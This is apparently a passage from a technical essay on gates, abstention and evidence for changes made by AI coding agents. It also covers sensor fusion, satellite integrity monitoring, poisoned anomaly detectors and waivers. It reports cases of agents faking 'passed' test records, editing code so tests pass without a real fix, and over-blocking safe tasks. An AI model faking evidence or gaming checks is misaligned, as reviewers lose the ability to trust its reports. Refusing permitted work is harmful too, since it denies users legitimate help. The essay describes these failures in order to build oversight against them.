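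Han's experiments also show that a run can produce a normal result even when one of its steps fails. In one task, agents chose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA, with a weight of 2 each. Two copies of a single news story supported DELTA, with a weight of 3 each. Under the rules, copies counted only once, so BETA led 4 to 3. In one run, the step that admitted reports counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4, but the agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and still answered BETA.

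Han deliberately broke the rules for admitting reports in 72 runs, and 43 of them still produced the correct answer. A monitor that checked only answers would have missed the faults in those 43 runs, so a correct answer is weak evidence that each step worked. Because Han introduced the faults, the result does not show how often deployed systems produce correct answers despite such faults.

Language models were unreliable at deciding when to abstain. Han gave a model 768 evidence packages whose decisive records were missing, so the right verdict was "unknown". With a generic prompt, the model gave a definite verdict on 576 of them. A prompt that explained the rules reduced this to 53 of the 533 packages for which the model returned a usable answer. When Han tried that prompt on another developer's system, the model answered "unknown" in all 28 cases where the decisive record was missing, but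 removing irrelevant records changed its verdict in 15 of 28 cases. Where ordinary software can apply the rules, it is safer to use it to decide when a gate should abstain.

### Evidence about the wrong thing

An inventory is little help if it points to the wrong source. *AI Reviews That Read Nothing* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a system that updates container images, which are packaged programs that run on servers. Before each update, an AI model reads the program's release notes and recommends whether to apply the update. To find the notes, a script usually guessed the program's code repository from the image's name.

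Mikhalev checked those guesses in September 2026 and found that the repository did not exist for 34 of 100 images. The next AI review of each would have had no release notes to read. When this happened, the last section of the review did include a note that the model could not retrieve the release notes. But the top line, which people read, was `NEEDS ATTENTION`, the same as for a real concern. One release of the program Dify updated four images and led to four such reviews, none of which contained any information about the update.

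These verdicts erred toward caution, so they did not let updates through. But they had the same defect as the refund gate's constant abstention, because a reader could not tell a worrying update from a failed lookup.

Publishers' labels did not solve the problem. Of the 48 images Mikhalev examined, 13 had a label naming the right repository and 30 had no label. The other five had labels that named the repository that builds the image instead of the one that contains the program.

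The new script accepts a repository only if it exists and contains the version that Mikhalev's servers are set to use. That version number comes from the servers' configuration, so a wrong guess about the repository cannot change it. If GitHub does not respond, the script returns "no verdict". The script can still accept a copy of the right repository by mistake, since a copy can contain the same version tags.

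### Comparing two counts

The owners of the payment program can check their log against the bank's ledger. For the month, the log contains 4,988 permission checks and the ledger contains 5,000 refunds. The learned detector found nothing unusual in the log, but the comparison shows 12 more refunds than permission checks, which the owners need to explain.

The comparison works because the bank records a refund when money moves, so a fault in the payment program's logging cannot remove it from the bank's ledger. But the ledger would not include refunds paid in store credit, so the owners would need to count those another way.

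Twelve is only the minimum number of refunds without a logged check. Let R be the set of refunds in the ledger and C the set of refunds with a logged check. Then

refunds without a check = |R| − |C| + (checks without a refund).

If customers cancelled 30 refunds after the program had checked permission, those 30 checks have no matching payment, so the number of refunds without a logged check is 5,000 − 4,988 + 30 = 42. For the same reason, equal totals would not prove that every refund had a check. The owners should match the two lists by order number and use the totals only as a quick first test.

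The owners cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. The program may have checked permission but failed to log it, the check may have taken place just before midnight at the end of the previous month, or the hidden call may have sent money without any check. The owners can look for the missing order numbers in the previous month's log, but any refund they cannot explain is still a reason to abstain.

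This comparison cannot stop the 12 refunds, because the money has already gone. It also cannot show in advance that the refund change is safe, because the log and the ledger could match perfectly while `refund()` still checks permission itself. It could support a gate on a later decision, such as whether to allow automatic refunds for another month.

### Combining readings when one may be wrong

Sometimes several sources measure the same quantity and disagree. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, gives a method for combining them that does not require anyone to find out which source is wrong. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single number, and a correct sensor's interval always contains the true value. Suppose a gate must keep a machine off if its temperature may be above 13 degrees, and three sensors report these intervals:

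- Sensor A: 8 to 12
- Sensor B: 11 to 13
- Sensor C: 14 to 15

Suppose also that at most one sensor is faulty. Then at least two are correct, so the true temperature must lie in at least two of the intervals. In general, if at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f intervals. Marzullo's method returns the range from the smallest value that lies in at least n − f intervals to the largest.

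To find it, a program sorts the endpoints of the intervals and moves from left to right, adding one to a count where an interval begins and subtracting one after it ends. Here the count reaches two at 11 and falls back to one after 12, so the result is 11 to 12. This is below the limit, so the machine may start.

In this case the gate can also identify sensor C as faulty, because its interval does not overlap the result. But the method doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor. Suppose B had reported 11 to 14 and C had reported 13 to 15. A and B overlap between 11 and 12, and B and C overlap between 13 and 14, so either A or C is wrong, but the gate can't tell which from the readings. The method returns the whole range from 11 to 14. Since part of that range is above the limit, the gate abstains.

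Marzullo points out that designers must reconsider their safety rules when they replace a number with an interval. The rule "open the relief valve if the pressure is too high" is unclear when only part of the interval is too high. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open if any value in the interval is too high. A rule that permits something risky, such as a gate's rule for passing, should require every value in the interval to be acceptable.

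### Where the limit on faults comes from

The original three readings give very different results under different assumptions about the number of faults:

| Maximum number of faulty sensors | Result | Verdict for a limit of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No value fits | Abstain |
| 1 | 11 to 12 | Pass |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | Abstain |

The readings rule out the first assumption, because A and C do not overlap. There could still be two faults, since the readings would be exactly the same if A and B were both faulty and the true temperature were 14.5 degrees. Disagreement can therefore prove a minimum number of faults, but agreement cannot rule out more.

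*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) makes this dependence explicit. It gives a computer-checked proof that the result always contains the true value, and the proof assumes the limit on faulty sensors as an axiom, without justifying it.

Owners have to justify that limit from what they know about the sensors, such as how often they fail and what could make several fail together. In the earlier example, three sensors each stick on one flight in 1,000. If they failed independently, two or more would stick on the same flight about three times in a million flights. With the shared residue, that rises to about 102 times in a million. The calculation that assumes at most one fault is the same in both cases, but it is much less trustworthy when the sensors share the residue.

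A faulty sensor can also make the result too wide to use. The number of sensors needed to prevent this depends on how sensors can fail:

| Kind of failure | Sensors needed for one fault | Sensors needed for two |
|---|---|---|
| The gate can always detect a failed sensor | 2 | 3 |
| A sensor can be wrong, but its interval has a known maximum width | 3 | 5 |
| A sensor can report any interval at all | 4 | 7 |

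A sensor that clearly reports its own failure is easier to tolerate than one that gives a plausible wrong reading, because the gate can exclude it. Excluding it reduces the number of sensors, n, by one. The gate may also reduce the limit on faulty sensors, f, by one, but only if that limit originally included failures of this kind. If the limit covered only wrong readings, f stays the same, and up to f of the remaining readings could still be wrong.

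Marzullo's result can also jump when a reading changes only slightly. If the lower end of sensor C's interval moves from 13.01 to 13, C starts to overlap with B, and the result expands from 11–12 to 11–13. A gate with a limit of 12.5 would switch from a pass to an abstention. Rushby generally prefers a later method by Schmid and Schossmaier, which, when one fault is possible, takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end. It returns 11–13 both before and after the change, which makes the verdict more stable but the initial range wider than necessary.

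### Deciding in advance whether a fault would show

Before an aircraft's satellite navigation receiver relies on its measurements, it calculates whether they would reveal a serious fault if there were one. This calculation is part of receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which checks whether the measured distances to different satellites are consistent.

A satellite navigation receiver has to work out four unknowns, which are its position in three dimensions and the error in its clock. Four satellites give it just enough measurements to do this, with none left over to check them. Navipedia's *RAIM* (2011) explains that a fifth satellite lets the receiver detect an inconsistency, and a sixth lets it exclude the faulty satellite and carry on.

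The positions of the satellites matter as well as their number. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, which is a bound on the position error. The probability that the error exceeds this bound without an alert is very small and is specified. If the protection level is too large for the planned manoeuvre, the receiver is not good enough for it, even if all the measurements agree. For one type of landing approach, the error limits are 35 metres vertically and 40 metres horizontally, and the probability of exceeding either without an alert must be below 2 in 10 million per approach.

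The textbook chapter *Advanced RAIM* gives a formula for the vertical protection level L:

2Q(L/σ₀) + Σ_k p_k Q((L − T_k)/σ_k) = P.

Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and P is the permitted risk. The first term covers ordinary errors, whose spread is σ₀. Each term in the sum covers one possible fault k, which has probability p_k. To look for that fault, the receiver calculates its position a second time without the affected satellites. T_k is the largest difference between the two positions that does not trigger an alert, and σ_k is the spread of errors in the second position.

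None of these quantities depends on the current measurements. The spreads come from the satellites' positions and the usual size of the errors, and the thresholds come from the acceptable rate of false alarms.

A simplified example, adapted from the chapter, has one coordinate and two instruments. Each instrument normally has a standard error of 1 metre and has a fault once in 10,000 uses. The receiver averages the two readings and raises an alert if the average differs from either of them by more than 3.36 metres. If the permitted risk is 2 in 10 million, ordinary errors contribute almost nothing and the formula becomes

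2 × 0.0001 × Q(L − 3.36) = 0.0000002.

So Q(L − 3.36) must be 0.001, which gives L − 3.36 = 3.09 and a protection level of 6.45 metres. The receiver can therefore calculate, before it takes a reading, that it can support a task that tolerates an error of 10 metres but not one that tolerates only 5.

The receiver then checks the readings. If they are 0 and 10 metres, their average of 5 metres differs from each by more than 3.36 metres, so the receiver raises an alert. If they are 0 and 4 metres, it reports 2 metres with a protection level of 6.45 metres. With only one instrument, a fault would go undetected once in 10,000 uses, far above the permitted risk, so the receiver could not give a protection level.

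Because satellites follow predictable orbits, planners can do the same calculation before a flight. The FAA (2009) told operators to delay, cancel or re-route a flight if they predicted that RAIM would be unavailable for more than five minutes on any part of it, though some aircraft with other working navigation equipment did not need the check. A predicted loss of RAIM is a reason not to fly as planned, whereas the stall warning on Air France 447 stopped sounding when its readings became invalid.

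RAIM cannot detect a fault that shifts all the measurements consistently. In the example, if both instruments were wrong by 20 metres in the same direction, they would still agree. The chapter calls faults that affect several satellites in one system "wide faults", and notes two recorded cases in GLONASS, Russia's navigation system. The receiver cannot learn from its own measurements how likely such faults are, so the probabilities have to come from other sources, such as the satellites' service history, ground monitoring and their operators' published commitments. According to the chapter, service history alone is not enough to guarantee such low probabilities.

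The owners of the refund gate can apply the same idea to a relevance test. Before running it, they should ask whether it would return "relevant" if an unresolved call did lead to `refund()`. The test based on the call graph would not. For a less predictable test, they could plant known dangerous calls in a copy of the program and count how many the test catches. The count would overstate the test's ability to catch real calls if the planted ones were easier to find, but a test that missed most of them would be unfit to dismiss an unresolved call as irrelevant.

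### Detectors that learn from contaminated data

Many detectors learn what to expect from past data and retrain regularly because normal behaviour changes. If faulty or malicious data enter the training set, the detector may learn to treat them as normal. A baseline for a no-new-gaps rule can similarly hide old faults, but a detector that keeps retraining can also become more permissive without anyone editing its rules.

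Rubinstein and colleagues measured this effect with traffic data from Abilene, a US research network. Their detector learned the main patterns in a week of traffic, then checked the next week's traffic for departures from them. It missed 3.67% of simulated attacks when trained on clean data, and 28% when contamination had raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. In a separate simulation, the researchers increased the contamination gradually, and within three weeks the detector was missing about half of the attacks.

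Before each retraining, the detector discarded any data it had flagged as abnormal. But when the contamination grew slowly, this safeguard removed only about 5% of it. The safeguard was circular, because the detector judged new data using a model it had learned from contaminated data.

The researchers' remedy uses robust statistics, which are methods that a minority of extreme values cannot easily distort. Their detector, Antidote, replaces measures based on averages with measures based on medians. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the number of daily refunds is far above normal. On five ordinary days the numbers are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. The contaminated data also include two days with 300 refunds each. The table compares an alarm set at the mean plus three standard deviations with a similar alarm based on medians:

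| Training data | Alarm based on the mean | Alarm based on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary days | Above 104 | Above 104 |
| Five ordinary days and two contaminated days | Above 428 | Above 109 |

The second alarm uses the median number of refunds and the median distance from that median, which is multiplied by 1.486 to make it comparable with a standard deviation. After contamination, a day with 400 refunds would trigger the second alarm but not the first.

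In the network tests, contamination had little effect on Antidote's model, while a moderate amount made the original detector perform almost as badly as random guessing. Rubinstein and colleagues report that Antidote also kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. With clean data, the two detectors performed almost equally well.

Robust statistics still depend on a limit on how much of the data is corrupted, and that limit cannot be learned from the data. If four of the seven days in the example had 300 refunds, the median would also be 300. The owners have to know that most of the training data are sound, just as users of Marzullo's method have to know how many sensors can fail. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* reports a compatible result for another kind of learning detector. An unrestricted attacker can contaminate the detector effectively,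 but suitable external constraints put a strict upper limit on what the attacker can gain.

One such constraint is a fixed reference that the detector cannot update. Suppose contamination raises the alarm threshold by 5% a week. Each step may look like ordinary growth, but after 15 weeks the threshold has more than doubled. Comparing it with the previous week's threshold would probably miss this, but comparing it with the original would reveal it. The business may really have grown, so the owners should check the increase against sales figures or the bank's ledger before letting the detector adopt the new threshold.

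## What to do with the abstentions that remain

Some gaps survive every method of analysis. Suppose the owners have accounted for 29 of the payment program's 30 unresolved calls. The last call takes its function name from a settings file that another team keeps on the live servers, where the gate cannot read it. A developer now proposes to move the permission check out of `refund()`. The gate abstains, and there are five ways to respond:

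| Response | In the refund example | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the gap | Replace the call by name with an explicit one | Anyone who can edit the code, including an AI agent |
| Obtain independent evidence | Read the settings file on the live servers | Anyone may collect it, but the gate's owners decide in advance which sources count |
| Limit the action | Keep the permission check inside `refund()` | The author of the change, if the gate can verify the limit |
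| Send the case to a person | Ask a security reviewer to examine the call | The gate, under rules its owners have set |
| Accept the risk | Merge the change under a waiver that expires in 30 days | The manager who answers for losses from refunds |

This division of authority is a proposal, and no standard seems to prescribe it. After a repair, new evidence or a limit, the gate runs again and can still block the change, so it matters little who suggested the response. A reviewer's approval or a waiver replaces the gate's verdict, so neither should come from the author of the change.

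Repair is the best response when it takes little work, because it also removes the gap for every later change. It is not always possible, as the coding agent showed when it failed on 17 of 47 missing calls.

### Replacing an agent's claims with fresh evidence

An AI agent that needs evidence to get past a gate may invent it. *Nidus* (2026) describes an agent that submitted records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The developers changed the system so that nobody could submit such a record without running the tests.

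*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) calls evidence "soft" if its value depends on the model's own output being correct, and "hard" if a verifier can check it without trusting the agent. For example, an agent's statement that the tests passed is soft evidence, and the result of rerunning the tests is hard evidence.

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate on this principle. The gate treats a status such as "tested" or "ready to merge" as a claim, and an agent's work can advance to that stage only if the evidence is fresh, belongs to the exact version of the source code under review, and can be checked mechanically.

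Huang and colleagues counted cases in which work passed the visible checks but failed hidden ones. An ordinary agent loop with a fixed computing budget produced 31 in 1,800 trials, and the gated loop produced 2. A third arrangement used a similar amount of computing and included a reviewer, but did not enforce the review. It produced 14, which suggests that much of the benefit came from making the review binding. The experiment covered 24 tasks and one family of models. The researchers use "proof" to mean evidence that the gate accepts, which does not guarantee that the program is correct.

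Fresh evidence may still not be independent. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026) points out that a coding agent tests its work by running code from the repository it has just edited, so the edit itself can make the test pass. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a broken "flush" command, which should force a program to write out any output it is holding in memory. If the agent instead makes the ordinary write command flush every time, a test that looks for flushed output will pass even though the flush command still does nothing.

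Fresh test results also provide no evidence about the hidden call to `refund()` if no test runs it. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a fuller set of conditions. Evidence must establish the required property, refer to the exact item under review and still be current. It must also be independent enough, and come from a source with enough authority, for the size of the risk.

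### Limiting the action

A limit lets part of the work go ahead without resolving the gap in the evidence. Keeping the permission check inside `refund()` is one such limit, because it makes the hidden call harmless whatever code it reaches.

Other limits only reduce the possible loss. The owners might ask the bank to reject any refund that would take the day's total above £500. The bank should enforce the cap because a fault in the payment program could also affect a cap inside it. Up to £500 a day could still be refunded without a permission check, so somebody has to accept that risk before the change merges.

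Many developers already limit what coding agents can do. In a survey of 203 developers who work with these agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 53% restricted what the agents could access and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions.

### Pauses that name what is missing

The refund gate originally gave the same output for a spelling correction and a dangerous change, so a reviewer had no idea where to start. A better abstention would include a record such as this:

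```
Verdict:          unable to determine
Not established:  every route to refund() checks permission
Gap:              one call, name read from the live settings file
Would settle it:  the current contents of that file
Next step:        ask the team that runs the live servers
```

*TRACE* (2026) similarly recommends that a deferral include the unresolved claim, the missing facts or assumptions, any known bounds, and the evidence that would reduce the uncertainty most.

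Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call a pause of this kind "informed abstention". It blocks an AI agent's next action, names the unmet condition and starts a specific recovery step. They distinguish three kinds of gap:

| What is missing | Example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Information the action requires | A request to give Sarah a bonus, when two employees are called Sarah | Ask which one |
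| Confirmation of the current state | A server that may not have restarted | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person |
| Authority | A $5,000 bonus that nobody has approved | State the exact payment and request approval |

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian have the organization decide which actions need approval and record this in the system's configuration. They don't leave the decision to the model because it can be wrong about which actions are sensitive, and an attacker can manipulate it into classifying a risky action as routine.

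The experiment tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated tasks. In the 120 hazardous tasks, the agent should have paused. In the 24 safe tasks, the user had already given the agent everything it needed. The table shows results for three of the models. Each cell gives the share of hazardous tasks the agent blocked, then the share of safe tasks it completed.

| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Checkpoint in software |
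|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

Telling GPT-4o to be careful made it block more hazardous actions, but it then completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. The checkpoint, which ran outside the model just before each action, struck a much better balance between blocking hazardous actions and completing safe tasks. It also named the missing condition every time it blocked an action, whereas Llama without a policy did so in about half of its refusals.

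The comparison between the checkpoint and the prompt alone is not entirely fair, because the agents with the checkpoint were also told not to ask again for approval the user had already given. Repeated requests for approval were a large part of the trouble in the prompt-only condition, so this instruction may account for some of the improvement. There were also only 24 safe tasks, so each one changes the second figure by about four percentage points.

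Sending cases to people works only if they have time to examine them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A record that points to one call in one file uses a reviewer's time better than a request to look over the whole change.

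Asking more reviewers can make things worse if the gate counts only approvals. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives an example in which each source supports a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. The claim starts with a 20% chance of being true. If two of three sources support it, the probability rises to about 39%. If two of six support it, the probability falls to about 0.1%, because the other four could have supported it but did not.

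A gate that requires two reviewers to call a gap harmless would treat these cases alike. A developer could keep asking reviewers until two of them called the gap harmless, so the gate has to record everyone who examined it. Wu's calculation also assumes that the sources make their errors independently, but reviewers who all read the same call graph would not.

### Waivers

A waiver is a recorded decision to go ahead although the gap remains. It should name the gap, the change covered, the person accepting the risk and the expiry date. A relevance finding states that the gap cannot make this change unsafe, whereas a waiver records that nobody knows whether it can, and that somebody with the authority to do so has accepted the possible loss.

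Recording a waiver as a finding of irrelevance would bring back the original mistake. Suppose a manager waives the unresolved call so that the refund change can merge before a holiday. If the gate records this as "gap irrelevant", the next developer will see a program with no open gaps, and a no-new-gaps rule will treat it as a sound baseline. The gate should instead keep the verdict "unable to determine" and record the waiver beside it, so that it abstains again on later changes that depend on the same gap.

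The expiry date needs a consequence, because the code keeps running after the waiver ends. The gate could block the next release until somebody closes the gap, or the program could switch off automatic refunds on that date. For a one-time action, such as a bank transfer, expiry only stops anyone from reusing the waiver.

People who cannot get a waiver may switch the gate off, as the team at Bashi AI did, and that leaves no record of which risk anyone accepted. Waivers can still become a routine, official way to ignore the gate, so the owners should count them and watch for gaps that somebody waives again every month.

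The person who signs may not bear the loss, which is a harder problem. A company can accept the risk of losing its own money. But if the gap might expose customers' medical records, a manager's signature is a much weaker reason to proceed, because the customers have not agreed to the risk.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, provide some evidence on how often reviewers would accept such a risk. They asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries what they would typically do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they could not verify it in time. Each person answered for changes written by people and for changes written mainly by AI:

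| Response | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Request specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and document the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

Approving a change and documenting the uncertainty is like a waiver, but it need not have an expiry date or involve anyone with authority over the risk. When the code is AI-written, far fewer reviewers would do this and more than twice as many would block the change. The difference in how many would ask another reviewer could be due to chance.

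These are statements about what people would do, and their behaviour may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 385 developers in which labelling a code revision as human or AI work had no clear effect on whether they accepted it. In the survey, fewer reviewers said they would ask for the specific evidence that might settle the matter, so some sound AI-written changes may stay blocked when one more test would have cleared them.

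### What abstention costs and gains

Google has measured the effect of abstention in automated program repair, where an AI agent tries to fix reported bugs and a person reviews its patches. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026) added two filters. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success. If it is below 50%, the system abstains. After the agent has produced a patch, automatic tests and a second model decide whether a developer should see it.

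The researchers tried the filters on 174 bugs reported by people at Google, with 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a test that the agent and the filters had not seen:

| Filters | Bugs remaining | Success on the first try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention only | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and a basic patch filter | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and a stricter patch filter | 25 | 35% |
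| Abstention and the strictest patch filter | 12 | 53% |

With the strictest filters, about half the patches were good, compared with one in nine without them. That saves reviewers a lot of time, but the filters also discarded useful work. The agent could fix 47 of the 174 bugs within 20 attempts, but the published rates imply that only about 17 of those 47 passed the abstention step. Used alone, the strictest patch filter would let through only 16% of the patches that passed the hidden test.

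The abstention model had neither the program's code nor the patch, but it still improved the results when the patch filter, which also had the bug report, ran after it. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to predict success once it has seen a patch. If they are right, a gate may benefit from deciding whether a case is suitable for automatic judgement before its model sees the agent's work.

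These filters can only remove patches, and a person still reviews the rest, so a mistaken abstention means a missed repair. The study therefore shows how abstention can save reviewers' time, but it does not measure how many unsafe changes a gate would stop by abstaining.

Measuring the benefit of abstention requires cases in which abstaining is the right answer, and evaluations can easily leave them out. Wu tested a system that reads a case's records and works out the reason for its outcome, or gives no answer if the evidence is too weak. The evaluation excluded every case whose correct answer was "not determinable", and only 33 cases remained. Wu acknowledges lacking the data to measure that benefit and makes no numerical claim about it.

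### Earning trust through a random audit

If the same kind of abstention keeps recurring, owners may want a relevance test to clear it automatically. A random audit can show whether the test is reliable enough to do this. At first, the gate still blocks every change with a gap but records which ones the test would have cleared. The owners then pick 300 of those changes at random, and somebody checks each one against independent evidence, such as the settings file or the code that chooses a call's destination.

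Let p be the share of cleared changes that are defective. The probability that 300 randomly chosen ones contain no defect is

(1 − p)^300.

If 1% of changes are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 4.9% chance of containing no defects. An audit of 300 changes that finds no defects therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the defect rate. For a clean sample of n changes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% needs about 3,000 changes.

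The audit removes the circularity because its result depends on something other than the gate's own evidence. If 5% of the cleared changes were defective, the chance of finding none among 300 would be about one in five million.

A good test can also fail to produce a clean sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 0.65% of the changes cleared by the independent relevance test were defective. At that rate, a sample of 300 cleared changes would be free of defects only about 14% of the time. Owners should decide before the audit what defect rate they can tolerate, and choose a sample large enough to tell whether the test meets it. Otherwise they may be tempted to repeat the audit until one comes out clean.

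The bound describes an average, and some kinds of change may be more dangerous than the average. If only 10 of the 300 changes involved payment code, a clean result for those 10 gives an upper bound of about 26%. Even the circular test that clears every unresolved call could pass the audit if dangerous changes were rare enough. If one cleared change in 10,000 were dangerous, a sample of 300 would contain no dangerous changes about 97% of the time. The 1% bound would be correct, but the test would still clear the refund change. The diff shows that this change removes a permission check, which gives the owners a specific reason not to apply the average to it. They should audit changes of that kind separately and send them to a person in the meantime.

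The audit needs evidence that the gate lacked, and sometimes that evidence is unavailable. Suppose the auditors cannot settle 6 of the 300 cases because the relevant records no longer exist. Dropping those cases would repeat the omission in Wu's evaluation. Counting all 6 as defects raises the upper bound to almost 4%. Auditors also make mistakes. If they detect only half of the defects, a clean result supports an upper bound of about 2% instead of 1%.

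The bound stops holding when the process that produces the gaps changes. A new version of the analysis tool, or a different AI agent writing the code, can create gaps unlike those in the sample. People and agents may also adapt, for example by putting awkward code in a directory whose gaps the test always clears. The gate should therefore select changes for audit unpredictably, and keep auditing after the test is allowed to clear gaps. If the gate audits one cleared change in 20, a new sample of 300 takes 6,000 clearances, so a small team may see its process change before it has enough audits to support a new bound.
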